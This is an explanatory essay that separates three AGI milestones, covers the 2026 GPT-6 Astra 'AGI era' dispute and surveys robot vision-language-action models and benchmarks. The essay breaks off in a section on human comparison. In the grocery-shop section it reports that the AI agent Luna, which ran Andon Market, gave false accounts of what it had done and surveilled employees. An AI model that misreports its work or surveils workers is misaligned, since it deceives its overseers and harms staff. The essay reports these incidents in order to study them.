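# Weak generalized AI, general-purpose multimodal AI and human-level practical AI as separate milestones

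## What are the three milestones, and what does each add?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most of what people do with their minds, unlike a program that only plays chess. The terms "AGI" and "human-level AI" cover at least three different achievements, though people often speak of them as one event. Weak generalized AI is one system with working competence in vision, hearing, movement and language, though it may be well below human level in each. General-purpose multimodal AI is one system that performs each task in those areas near human level when a person sets the tasks one at a time. "Multimodal" means that it handles several kinds of input and output, such as images, sound and text. Human-level practical AI is a fully active AGI that finds, plans and finishes open-ended work in the world unaided, about as well as a person.

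A public quarrel in September 2026 was largely about this difference. On 3 September OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Three days after the release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted "AGI has arrived". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales predicted in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

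A week after the release, the AGI Society, a body of researchers in the field, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a threshold. It added that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) quotes Brockman describing AGI as a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", no longer tied to a trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalled that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise. He now thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold.

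Huang had accepted a specific test six months earlier. In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang answered that AGI by that measure was already here, and pointed out that Fridman had not required the company to keep its value (Fortune, 2026). Roytburg (2026) noted in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang's September post left out the billion-dollar company.

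People could agree fully on what Astra can do and still have much of this disagreement. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus called the model impressive and a genuine advance by several accounts, but he doubted its performance on open-ended tasks in the real world, which is a doubt about human-level practical AI. Walsh's point about the eight-year-old concerns general-purpose multimodal AI, since he was asking whether Astra matches people on every cognitive task. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that he had asked GPT-5.6, an older OpenAI model, to move his playlists from iTunes to Spotify. The model finished the job, but he had to "babysit" it for three hours. That counts as a success if the standard is task performance, but not if the model has to work unaided.

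Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, raised a more basic objection, telling Information Age that no definition of AGI is stable enough to settle whether Astra qualifies. Her objection is strong against treating AGI as a single threshold, but weaker against milestones that state separately how many things a system must do, how well, and with how much help.

### Narrow and general AI

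A narrow AI system performs one clearly defined task or set of tasks. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess. A general system handles a wide range of tasks, including some that its builders did not have in mind.

A system's generality is a poor guide to its ability. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, describes the pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models (systems trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word) as general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI therefore arrived with language models. He reasons that predicting the next word well takes a great deal of knowledge about the world, so a model trained on this one task can attempt an open-ended range of others. He and Peter Norvig had already argued in a 2023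 essay that AGI was here.

On that view, breadth is enough, but most other definitions, including the oldest, require more. The physicist Mark Gubrud first used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed. The researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term in the 2000s, meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. A language model that attempts every task but gets half of them wrong would meet Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard but not Legg and Goertzel's.

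### Breadth, performance level and autonomy

These positions differ on three scales. Breadth is how many kinds of task a system can do at all. Performance level is how well it does them, compared with a stated group of people. Autonomy is how much it does without a person setting, checking or correcting its steps.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues gave the fullest statement of this approach in "Levels of AGI" (2023), a Google DeepMind paper. They examined nine earlier definitions and then built a grid with columns for narrow and general systems and rows for levels of performance.

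| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example, as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | online marketplaces where people do small tasks |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | none |
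| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | none |

The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. A program that writes English is measured against people who are literate and fluent in English, and matching the median of that group is harder than matching the median of all people. A general system's level depends on its minimum performance across most cognitive tasks, so a few excellent results do not raise it. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, and therefore rated them "Emerging AGI".

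The same grid comes with no procedure for working out Astra's level. Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks count or what share of them a system must pass, and they proposed no benchmark. They expected the share to be very high but below 100%, because individual people's abilities are uneven too. This bears on Walsh's prediction. They wrote that to show a system falls short of a level, it is enough to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. But if the pass mark is below 100%, a critic would need to find a good number of trivial failures, not just one.

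The choice of performance level also explains some of the complaints about moving goalposts. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, drew up ten tasks and proposed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. One task is to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Forrester, a consultancy, objected that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The objection seems fair for the screenplay, at least, because very few skilled screenwriters could write one that good, which puts the required performance near the 99th percentile of the profession.

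Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), objected that the grid treats generality as a yes-or-no property, and proposed five grades of it. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues compare systems by the lowest performance they reach across tasks, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel look at the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered. The criticism matters for weak generalized AI in particular, because a system that sees and talks but cannot move anything is plainly broader than a chess program, yet a two-column grid has no separate place for it.

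*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of rival AGI definitions, raises the concern that Google DeepMind wrote the framework and nobody has set a procedure for revising its levels or choosing its benchmarks. It adds that the link from percentiles to levels needs more specification. Google DeepMind researchers have since taken up part of the measurement problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which argues that existing tests miss much of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people, and proposes a taxonomy of the abilities that an AGI should match.

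"Levels of AGI" rates autonomy on a separate scale with six levels. At level 0 a person does everything. At level 1 the person controls the task and uses the AI as a tool for routine parts, such as translating a sign. At level 2 the AI is a consultant that takes on a substantial role, but only when asked, for instance to summarise a pile of documents. At level 3 it is a collaborator that works with the person as an equal, and they agree on goals and tasks together. At level 4 the AI leads the work while a person guides it, comments or does sub-tasks. At level 5 the AI is a fully autonomous agent, which Morris and colleagues assumed would act as people want without constant oversight and would know when to consult them.

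They kept this scale separate from the grid because, in their account, greater capability makes higher autonomy possible but does not determine it. Even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, people learning to drive will still need a car that lets them do the driving. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) goes further and treats autonomy as a design decision. Its running example is a single agent whose model, tools and environment stay fixed while the developer changes how much the user has to do.

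"Autonomy" is slightly ambiguous, because it can mean how much independence a developer gives a system or how much the system can use well. The two can differ, since a developer can let a poor system run unsupervised or make an excellent one wait for instructions. For a milestone of ability, the useful measure is how little help a system needs to do work of the required standard.

### The milestones on the three scales

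With the scales in place, the definitions are short.

| Milestone | Breadth | Performance level | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak generalized AI | vision, hearing, movement and language in one system | working competence, possibly well below human level | none required |
| General-purpose multimodal AI | the same areas | near human level on each task | none required; a person sets the tasks one at a time |
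| Human-level practical AI | the same areas, in open-ended work | about as well as a person | finds, plans and finishes the work unaided |

Weak generalized AI adds breadth that narrow systems lack. General-purpose multimodal AI raises the performance level, and human-level practical AI adds autonomy. Under these definitions, a system that reaches a later milestone has also reached the earlier ones.

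The words "one system" matter because a company can't meet the milestone by combining the abilities of separate systems. Within days of the Astra launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By OpenAI's account, an internal model stronger than Astra generated the proposed proof, and the company then used Astra to formalise and verify it. The AGI Society cited the case as a warning against crediting any single system with what a company's systems can do together. The same caution applies to a company with an excellent robot and a separate, excellent chatbot.

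None of the milestones exactly matches a cell in the Morris grid. Weak generalized AI is closest to "Emerging AGI", but Morris and colleagues limited their general column to non-physical tasks because most definitions of AGI concern cognitive work and robotics was lagging behind. They held that physical skill makes a system more general but is not required for AGI. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) instead defines five levels for robots, from one that performs a single task, such as grasping an object, to an all-purpose robot that can meet a wide range of daily human needs. The ChatGPT of 2023 did not qualify as weak generalized AI because it could not move anything, although Morris and colleagues already counted it as an emerging AGI.

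General-purpose multimodal AI resembles "Competent AGI", but it adds movement and must cover every task, while Morris and colleagues require only most. Human-level practical AI would combine at least that level of ability with autonomy level 5. Morris and colleagues did not expect this combination. They thought full autonomy would probably work only with Exceptional AGI or superintelligence, at or above the 99th percentile, but gave no data for this prediction. People of average skill run households and businesses without supervision, so median ability does not obviously rule out independence. But an owner may reasonably want a machine to be much better than the average employee before leaving it alone, particularly if its mistakes are strange.

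Several well-known definitions of AGI can be placed in the same way:

- The Agüera y Arcas and Norvig view comes closest to weak generalized AI, without the requirement of movement.
- Legg's machine that does the cognitive tasks people typically do is nearest to general-purpose multimodal AI, again without a body.
- OpenAI's charter speaks of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That is nearest to human-level practical AI, though it asks for better than human results. Johnson's complaint about it is that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward.
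- Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1,000,000. His test also points toward human-level practical AI, as does Fridman's billion-dollar company, but both measure only the ability to make money.

Brockman's and Huang's statements remain hard to classify by these milestones. Brockman emphasized Astra's ability to operate a computer most, which suggests something between performing tasks well and working unaided. Huang's post included no details that would help classify his statement.

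The three labels are not standard terms, and two of them resemble phrases with settled meanings elsewhere. The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind, and "weak AI" for the claim that computers are useful tools for studying minds. The "weak" in weak generalized AI refers only to modest performance. In the European Union's AI Act, "general-purpose AI model" is a legal category for models that show significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A model can qualify even if it cannot move and does not reach human level on each task.

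### One shop, three systems

Suppose that someone opens a small grocery and wants an AI system to do as much of the work as possible.

A weak generalized AI could help with almost every task in a shop, but the owner could not leave it unsupervised. It can see through a camera that the bread shelf is half empty, usually give the right answer when a customer asks the price of eggs, and slowly put tins on a shelf with a robot arm, dropping a few. A single system can do all these tasks, whereas an earlier shop would have needed a separate machine for each. But someone still has to repeat the questions it mishears, pick up the tins and check the prices, so it may save almost no labour.

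General-purpose multimodal AI would do each of those tasks about as well as a shop assistant. When asked, it could count the stock accurately, write a sensible order for next week, unpack the delivery or draw up a staff rota. The owner would still have to decide when to count the stock, notice that the delivery doesn't match the order, remember a promise made to a regular customer, and see that the rota leaves nobody to open up on Saturday. The AI would do most of the labour, and the owner would spend the day giving instructions and checking results.

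With human-level practical AI, the owner could hand over the keys, a bank account and a goal. The system would find out what the neighbourhood buys, stop stocking products that do not sell, pay the rent on time and deal with a broken fridge nobody told it about. A person might still set spending limits and sign the lease, because the law requires a legal person to sign, but neither task counts as helping with the work.

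Andon Labs, a startup that tests how autonomous AI systems behave in real situations, has tried something close to this. It began with a vending machine at the San Francisco office of the AI company Anthropic, which an AI agent was meant to run without human input. Shops and cafes followed within a year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). For Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, the startup signed a three-year lease and gave an agent named Luna $100,000 and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna designed the shop, then advertised for human staff and interviewed them by phone, because the shop could not operate without them, according to blooloop's *Andon Market*.

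Andon Labs set the agent near the top of the autonomy scale. Its breadth was incomplete because the shop still needed people for physical work. Its performance was mixed, since the hiring worked but KTVU also reported trouble with staff schedules and large, unnecessary orders. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), lists false statements about what the agent had done, surveillance of employees and an attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan. In September, the Chinese outlet Huxiu, in *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), described an AI-run San Francisco shop, apparently the same one, that had fallen behind on its rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in its first four months.

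The loss is weak evidence, because many shops with human managers lose money in their first months. The attempted hire is stronger evidence, because a manager of ordinary ability would have noticed that someone living in Afghanistan can't work as a shop assistant in San Francisco.

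## What does it take for one system to see, hear, move and use language?

Luna, the agent that ran Andon Market, hired human staff because it could not lift a box. For decades, engineers treated sight, hearing, movement and language as separate problems. A speech recogniser turned sound into text, a vision program labelled photographs, and a robot arm repeated a motion that a programmer had written. These lines of work began to merge when researchers put words, pictures, sounds and movements into a common format, so one neural network could learn from all of them.

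### Turning everything into tokens

Before a language model processes text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a number from a fixed list. The model takes in a sequence of these numbers and predicts the next one. This works for any kind of sequence, so the numbers can also stand for button presses or motor movements.

Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, used this method to build Gato, a DeepMind system that played video games, described pictures, chatted and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. They converted each kind of data by a simple rule:

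- Text became pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000, numbered from 0.
- Images became squares of 16 by 16 pixels, in reading order. A small network turned each square into a list of numbers that the main network could use.
- Button presses became whole numbers below 1,024.
- Joint angles and motor forces, which vary smoothly, were harder. Software scaled each value to between −1 and 1, sorted it into one of 1,024 equal bins and numbered the bins from 32,000 upwards.

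For instance, a motor command that scales to 0.5 lies three-quarters of the way from −1 to 1, so it falls in bin 768 and becomes token 32,768.

For a robot task, the tokens for what the cameras and joints report come first, then a separator, then the tokens for what the robot did, and so on for each moment in turn. Reed and colleagues fed these sequences, mixed with ordinary text and captioned pictures, to a transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT. Training adjusted the network to make this quantity as small as possible:

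loss = −Σ m(l) · log p(s_l | s_1, …, s_(l−1))

Here p is the probability the network assigns to the correct token s_l given the preceding tokens. The factor m(l) is 1 for text and actions and 0 for images and sensor readings. Gato therefore learned to predict only text and actions, using images and sensor readings as context.

The process runs in reverse to control the arm. The network receives an example of the task and the current camera images, then produces action tokens one at a time. Software turns each token back into a motor command, the arm moves, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats 20 times a second.

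Software handles sound the same way, slicing a recording into pieces a few hundredths of a second long and turning each piece into tokens or a list of numbers. Gato's training data contained no sound, so it could not hear. In 2017, Kaiser and colleagues had trained an earlier network, MultiModel, on eight speech, image and text tasks, but it did not control a robot.

### How good was Gato?

Gato had 1.18 billion parameters, the numbers in a network that are adjusted during training. Reed and colleagues kept it that small so it could run fast enough to control a real robot arm. They trained it on 604 tasks and scored each simulated control task on a scale where 0 matched random actions and 100 matched the specialist program that had supplied its training examples. Gato scored at least 50 on more than 450 of the 604 tasks.

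The "expert" on this scale is another program, so the result does not compare Gato with people. On Atari, Gato equalled or beat the average human player in 23 games. A second network of the same design, trained only on Atari, beat the average player in 44, so at this size, training on many kinds of task made Gato worse at Atari. Gato's conversation was usually relevant but often superficial or wrong. With the real arm, it stacked one set of unfamiliar shapes in 24.5% of attempts and another in 66.5%, about the same as a program trained only to stack.

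Gato therefore came close to weak generalized AI, lacking only hearing.

### Does learning one skill help with another?

A single network would have an advantage over separate ones if practice at one skill improved the others. Reed and colleagues tested this with a new stacking task. Every robot example in Gato's training showed a red block going onto a blue one. They used a hand controller to record 500 demonstrations of a blue block going onto a green one, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes. After further training on these demonstrations, Gato succeeded in 60% of attempts on the real arm. A network trained only on these demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts, or 0.5%.

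The gap is large, but it does not show that captions or Atari games helped with stacking. Gato had already trained on hundreds of thousands of stacking episodes, most of them simulated, and these alone might account for the difference. Another experiment in the paper separates the causes better. It compared versions of a smaller Gato with different earlier training on four tasks held back from that training. On two tasks without images, earlier training on everything worked best, while training only on text and pictures did not help on one and hurt on the other. Text and pictures did help on a third task, finding apples in a simulated 3D world, where the scenes look fairly natural. On the fourth, a boxing game, the network with no earlier training did best.

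So skills transferred between similar tasks, and pictures helped where the task was partly visual. The evidence that language improves movement itself was weak. Later robots fit this pattern. Text and pictures help them a great deal in working out which object a person means, but much less in picking it up.

### From Gato to vision-language-action models

Google's PaLM-E, from early 2023, fed camera images into a very large language model, which wrote plans in words. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, place it in the slow, deliberating half of a two-part robot, in which a language model plans the action and a faster controller moves the arm.

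RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023, removed that division. Google trained a multimodal language model to produce robot actions directly. Neural networks that take in images and instructions and output robot movements are now called vision-language-action models. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, compares RT-2's importance with that of GPT-3, the 2020 model that could translate, answer trivia questions and do many other tasks without separate training for each. Unlike Gato, whose training started from random parameter values, RT-2 started from a network already trained on images and text from the web, so it began robot training with some knowledge of everyday objects such as bananas.

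The company Physical Intelligence has developed the design further. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe its April 2026 model, which works in four stages:

1. A planner takes a request such as "clean the kitchen" and writes the next step, such as "open the fridge door".
2. An image generator draws what the robot's cameras should show a few seconds later if the step goes well. It draws a new picture at least every four seconds.
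3. A network of about 4 billion parameters takes in the instruction, the drawing, up to four camera views with recent frames, and the positions of the robot's joints.
4. A smaller network of 860 million parameters, the "action expert", produces the next 50 movement commands, or one second of motion on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of these before it gets a new set.

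The last stage differs from Gato. Picking movement tokens one by one is slow, so the action expert starts with random values for all 50 commands and refines them together in five passes.

Ai and colleagues also found a way to use poor demonstrations. Earlier models trained mostly on good ones, because a network that learns from both tends to average them. The team labelled each example with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether it contained a mistake. When the robot works, its instructions specify quality 5 and no mistakes. Without the labels, the model completed fewer tasks per hour.

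Google DeepMind has followed a similar path. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) added the ability to reason before moving and to transfer motions between different robots. Gemini Robotics 2 extended control from the arms to the whole body in July (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*), and Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed in November.

### Does a team of networks count as one system?

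Under a strict reading, "one system" means one set of weights, the numbers that make up a trained network. Reed and colleagues insisted on this for Gato, pointing out that many earlier programs used the same design for every task but trained a separate copy for each.

Few of the leading robots in 2026 would pass. π0.7 uses a separately trained planner and a separate image generator. Google released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model for understanding video and directing tools and other robots, alongside the model that moves the robot, as Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, explain. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes an entry in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest of simulated housework. Despite the title, the entry hands 14 of the 100 tasks to an agent built on GPT-6 Astra, because Astra could do some tasks that the trained robot policy could not. (A policy,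 in robotics, is whatever turns observations into actions.)

A looser reading accepts a language model that calls on other modules when needed, but information can get lost between the parts. Ai and colleagues give the example of "open the fridge door", which does not specify how the arm should grip the handle. They added the drawn goals partly to convey what a sentence leaves out, and the drawings helped the robot follow unusual instructions better.

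Ruling out every system with parts seems too strict, since users care whether the parts work together. A reasonable test is a request that needs several senses at once, such as "bring me whatever is beeping". If the system can locate the sound, recognise the object, fetch it and say what it was, without a person passing information between modules, it is fair to call it one system. By the same reasoning, π0.7 and its planner are one system.

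### What can robots do now?

The developers' best results are good but uneven. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 made espresso, folded laundry and built boxes about as well as the company's earlier models, each trained for only one of those jobs. It also folded shirts with a pair of industrial arms, although its training data had no examples of those arms folding laundry. It did as well as expert human operators who were trying the task on those arms for the first time by remote control. This comparison is generous to the robot, because a person folding a shirt by hand would set a much higher standard.

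Robots often still need help with new tasks. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer when a person talked it through the steps. The company could then train the planner on that coaching so that the robot did the job alone. In October, the company opened its models to outside developers, who upload their own data and adapt a model to their robot and task (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). Developers would have less need for this service if they could rely on the models to work immediately.

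*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the model of that name as Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model. The company tested it on more than 200 tasks, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese news report. Success at closing the lid of a toolbox rose from 0% with the earlier model to 93%. Taking down a hanging mug and setting it on a table rose from 29% to 75%, and sweeping rubbish into a dustpan from 0% to 52%. On a Mercedes production line, the model succeeded in 96% of attempts. One reader commented that the other 4%, or one failure in every 25 attempts, is what matters on an assembly line.

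Generalist, another robotics company, raised its average success rate on several simple tasks from 64% to 99% with its GEN-1 model in April 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*. Its successor, GEN-1.5, can attempt a task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. In one case, researchers took away the brush a robot was using to sweep blocks into a bowl and gave it a banana, and the robot swept with the banana. Generalist says a short demonstration mostly brings out a skill the model almost has already.

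All these companies chose the tasks they reported. In September, Zhang and colleagues, mostly from universities in China and the United States, ran an outside test of whether a general language model could control a robot without robot-specific training. They used RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 tabletop tasks. At each turn, GPT-6 Astra received three camera views and the position of the robot's arms, then chose where the hands should go next. Ordinary software calculated the joint movements. The researchers ran each task 50 times and compared the results with those of 40 trained robot policies on the public leaderboard.

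Astra had the highest average success rate, at 22.48%. The best of the trained policies, DM0.5, averaged 19.34%. π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model that many teams still build on, averaged 6.91%.

| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization (standard and randomised conditions) | 30.50% | 10.95% | 8.17% |
| Precision | 4.00% | 16.75% | 5.50% |
| Long sequences of steps | 8.25% | 19.50% | 14.67% |
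| Memory | 38.67% | 47.44% | 4.56% |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.00% | 2.08% | 1.67% |

Astra's lead comes entirely from generalization and open-ended instructions. It also had an advantage over the trained policies, because Zhang and colleagues gave only the language models a written description of each task and its scoring stages. But the description alone does not explain Astra's results, because GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, had the same text and controls and succeeded in only 0.88% of attempts.

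Robots do well on tasks their makers have trained them on, but on a broad set of tasks from outside the company, the strongest entry failed more than three-quarters of the time.

### Why movement lags behind language

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but very hard to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has refined sight and movement in animals over hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without effort and underestimate how difficult they are, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels difficult.

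In a RoboDojo task based on the tile game mahjong, Astra picked the tile that matched its opponent's play, which is the part that requires knowledge of the game. But it did not complete the task in any of its 50 attempts, while the best trained policy completed it 90% of the time. Astra also scored 2% at building a tower, and one attempt failed because it knocked the tower over while reaching for the next block. However, it scored 60% at pushing a T-shaped block into position, a task on which no trained policy reached 1%.

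Moravec's explanation concerns people more than machines, however. Several more direct causes are at work.

**Data.** Developers could collect text that already existed, but someone has to record robot movements. The size of the gap between text and robot data depends heavily on whether one counts tokens or hours. Gato's data from the real arm consisted of 15,700 episodes of 20 seconds each, or about 87 hours and 980 million tokens. Lee notes that GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens. At roughly three words for every four tokens and 250 words a minute, a person would need about 15 million hours to read that much. The table applies the same arithmetic to two recent robot datasets, assuming that an hour of recording yields as many tokens as it did for Gato.

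| Training data | Hours | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gato's real-robot data (2022) | 87 | 1 billion |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) | over 100,000 | over 1.1 trillion |
| Generalist's data (April 2026) | over 500,000 | over 5.6 trillion |
| GPT-3's text (2020) | 15 million, as reading time | 300 billion |

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) is a vision-language-action model whose training data come from real robots. Measured in hours, GPT-3's training data are about 170,000 times as large as the data for Gato's robot arm and 30 times as large as Generalist's. But measured in tokens, Generalist's data are nearly 19 times as large as GPT-3's.

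The token comparison overstates how much information the robot data contains. Gato's arm produced roughly 156 tokens every twentieth of a second, but 128 of them were squares of camera image, and most of those would hardly change from one moment to the next. A page of text contains more new information than a minute of video of the same table. Robot data now lacks variety more than volume, and a recording made with one robot may not suit another with longer arms or a different hand. GEN-1's improvement came after Generalist's data passed 500,000 hours, which suggests that more data helps, though the company also scaled up its models and computing power.

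A chatbot can take ten seconds over a sentence without harm, but a robot must react much faster to catch a falling cup. π0.7 is designed for a delay of at most 240 milliseconds between the camera image and the response, which limits the size of its network. Astra chose one movement per turn, and in one recorded failure it missed an object on a moving conveyor belt.

**Hardware.** All the arms in the π0.7 experiments had a gripper with two parallel jaws, and the model received camera images and joint positions but no touch data. People rely on touch constantly, for instance to find keys in a pocket or notice that a glass is slipping. Better software can only partly make up for these hardware limits.

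Robots can cause damage when they fail, whereas a language model can write a thousand wrong answers in training without breaking anything. Zhang and colleagues ran their main test of Astra in simulation, partly to avoid this risk and partly because real trials are slow and they could not have run dozens of rival policies on the same machine. They also tried Astra on real robots, but stopped after it repeatedly made unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment. Nobody was hurt. A developer who must repair the robot after a bad attempt can make fewer attempts, which keeps data scarce.

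### Does joining the senses lead to general intelligence?

Researchers disagree about whether one system that could see, hear, move and talk competently would be a step towards human-level intelligence or a dead end.

In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), Spiegel, then a doctoral student at Brown University, argues that the multimodal approach is a dead end. He says a general intelligence must be able to repair a car, untie a knot or prepare food, and that these problems cannot be reduced to handling symbols. He contrasts them with Othello, a board game that two people can play entirely with pen and paper. Researchers had trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves and found that they could read the state of the board from its internal activity, which looked like evidence that predicting tokens produces a model of the world. Spiegel objects that Othello moves fully determine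 the board, whereas no description of a kitchen fully determines the kitchen. He adds that even the Othello network had learned rules of thumb that fail in some games.

Spiegel also objects to how developers join the senses. They usually train a module for each kind of data and then map the modules' outputs into a shared space of numbers. He doubts that a coherent concept can form there, because much of the meaning remains in the separate modules that turn those numbers back into pictures, words or movements. Dividing the data this way may also be wrong, because people read, see, speak and move with overlapping mental machinery, and a road sign is both text and image. He would prefer a single perception system for everything the machine sees and a single action system for both writing and handling objects, trained through interaction with an environment.

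π0.7 has something like the joint that worries him. Its designers deliberately prevent the action expert's training from altering the larger network that handles images and language. They teach the larger network about movement through a separate set of action tokens. This makes training more stable, but it is an engineer's decision about how seeing and moving should fit together, and Spiegel's objection is to exactly that kind of decision.

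Agüera y Arcas takes nearly the opposite view. He told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. He accepts that people with brain damage may lose language and still do mathematics or play chess. But he argues that language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in a language model, and that the model can call on other modules where it is weak. Vision and movement would then be additions to an existing intelligence.

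The RoboDojo test gives some support to each side. A model that OpenAI had not built as a robot controller beat 40 policies built for that purpose, and a week after its release an OpenAI employee had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, which produced a good picture after five rounds (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that such models only manipulate symbols. The model also adjusted to unexpected changes. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the directions of its movement controls in a simple pick-up task without telling it, it still succeeded in four of eight trials that it had previously solved, and in one of them its output stated that its sense of forward and back was reversed.

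But GPT-5.5 is also fluent in English, and it succeeded less than 1% of the time, so fluency isn't enough for physical skill. Something more made the difference between the two models, perhaps the better spatial reasoning that Williams describes. Astra's failures at precise and two-handed work are also what we would expect if Spiegel is right, though Zhang and colleagues caution that they cannot tell whether such failures come from missing physical knowledge, poor perception or awkward controls.

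Separating the milestones resolves much of the dispute. Agüera y Arcas claims only breadth. Spiegel predicts that joined-up models will fail in the near term to reach human-level AGI, which would need performance far above 22%. A system could reach weak generalized AI by the route he criticises without contradicting his prediction. The main open question is whether more data and larger models of the present kind will bring precision. The rapid gains from GPT-5.5 to Astra and from 0% to 93% on a toolbox lid make that more plausible than it was when Spiegel wrote, but neither shows that the same gains will extend to most physical work.

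### How far has this milestone been met?

Weak generalized AI exists under the looser reading of "one system". A language model that understands speech and images and directs a vision-language-action model can see, hear, move and use language. Sweeping a floor successfully half the time is enough movement ability for this milestone. Forecasting questions that require a robot to assemble a model car set a higher standard for movement.

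It is less clear whether a single set of weights can do all four. OpenAI's GPT-4o combined text, images and sound in one network in 2024, which would already meet any definition that leaves out movement. Gato and the vision-language-action models combine text, images and movement, and Astra, a general model, did so without special training. None of these tests included hearing, since Gato and π0.7 take no sound as input and Zhang and colleagues gave Astra none. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists a November announcement in which Google offered a general model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, for general-purpose robotics. Gemini models have long accepted sound, so this one is an obvious candidate for combining all four abilities, provided that the same network both processes the sound and chooses the movements.

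Hearing is unlikely to be the obstacle, because speech recognition is far more mature than robot control. Astra's trials on real hardware ended with broken equipment, so it is unclear whether movement counts as "working" outside simulation. In a convincing demonstration, one network would control a real robot in an unfamiliar kitchen and carry out a spoken request to find the beeping appliance and switch it off. Testers would then make enough different requests to show that nobody had trained the network for that particular task.

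## When is a system near human level on each task?

General-purpose multimodal AI must do each task in vision, hearing, movement and language about as well as a person. A robot that found the beeping appliance and switched it off would not meet this standard if it were far slower and clumsier than a person. Testing this requires choosing which person to compare the system with and which tasks to set, and both choices can change the result.

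### Which human, and which tasks?

In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) imagines a company that unveils a human-level AI. A customer asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number, and it fails at both. The company explains that the product works as advertised, because most people can't do these things either.

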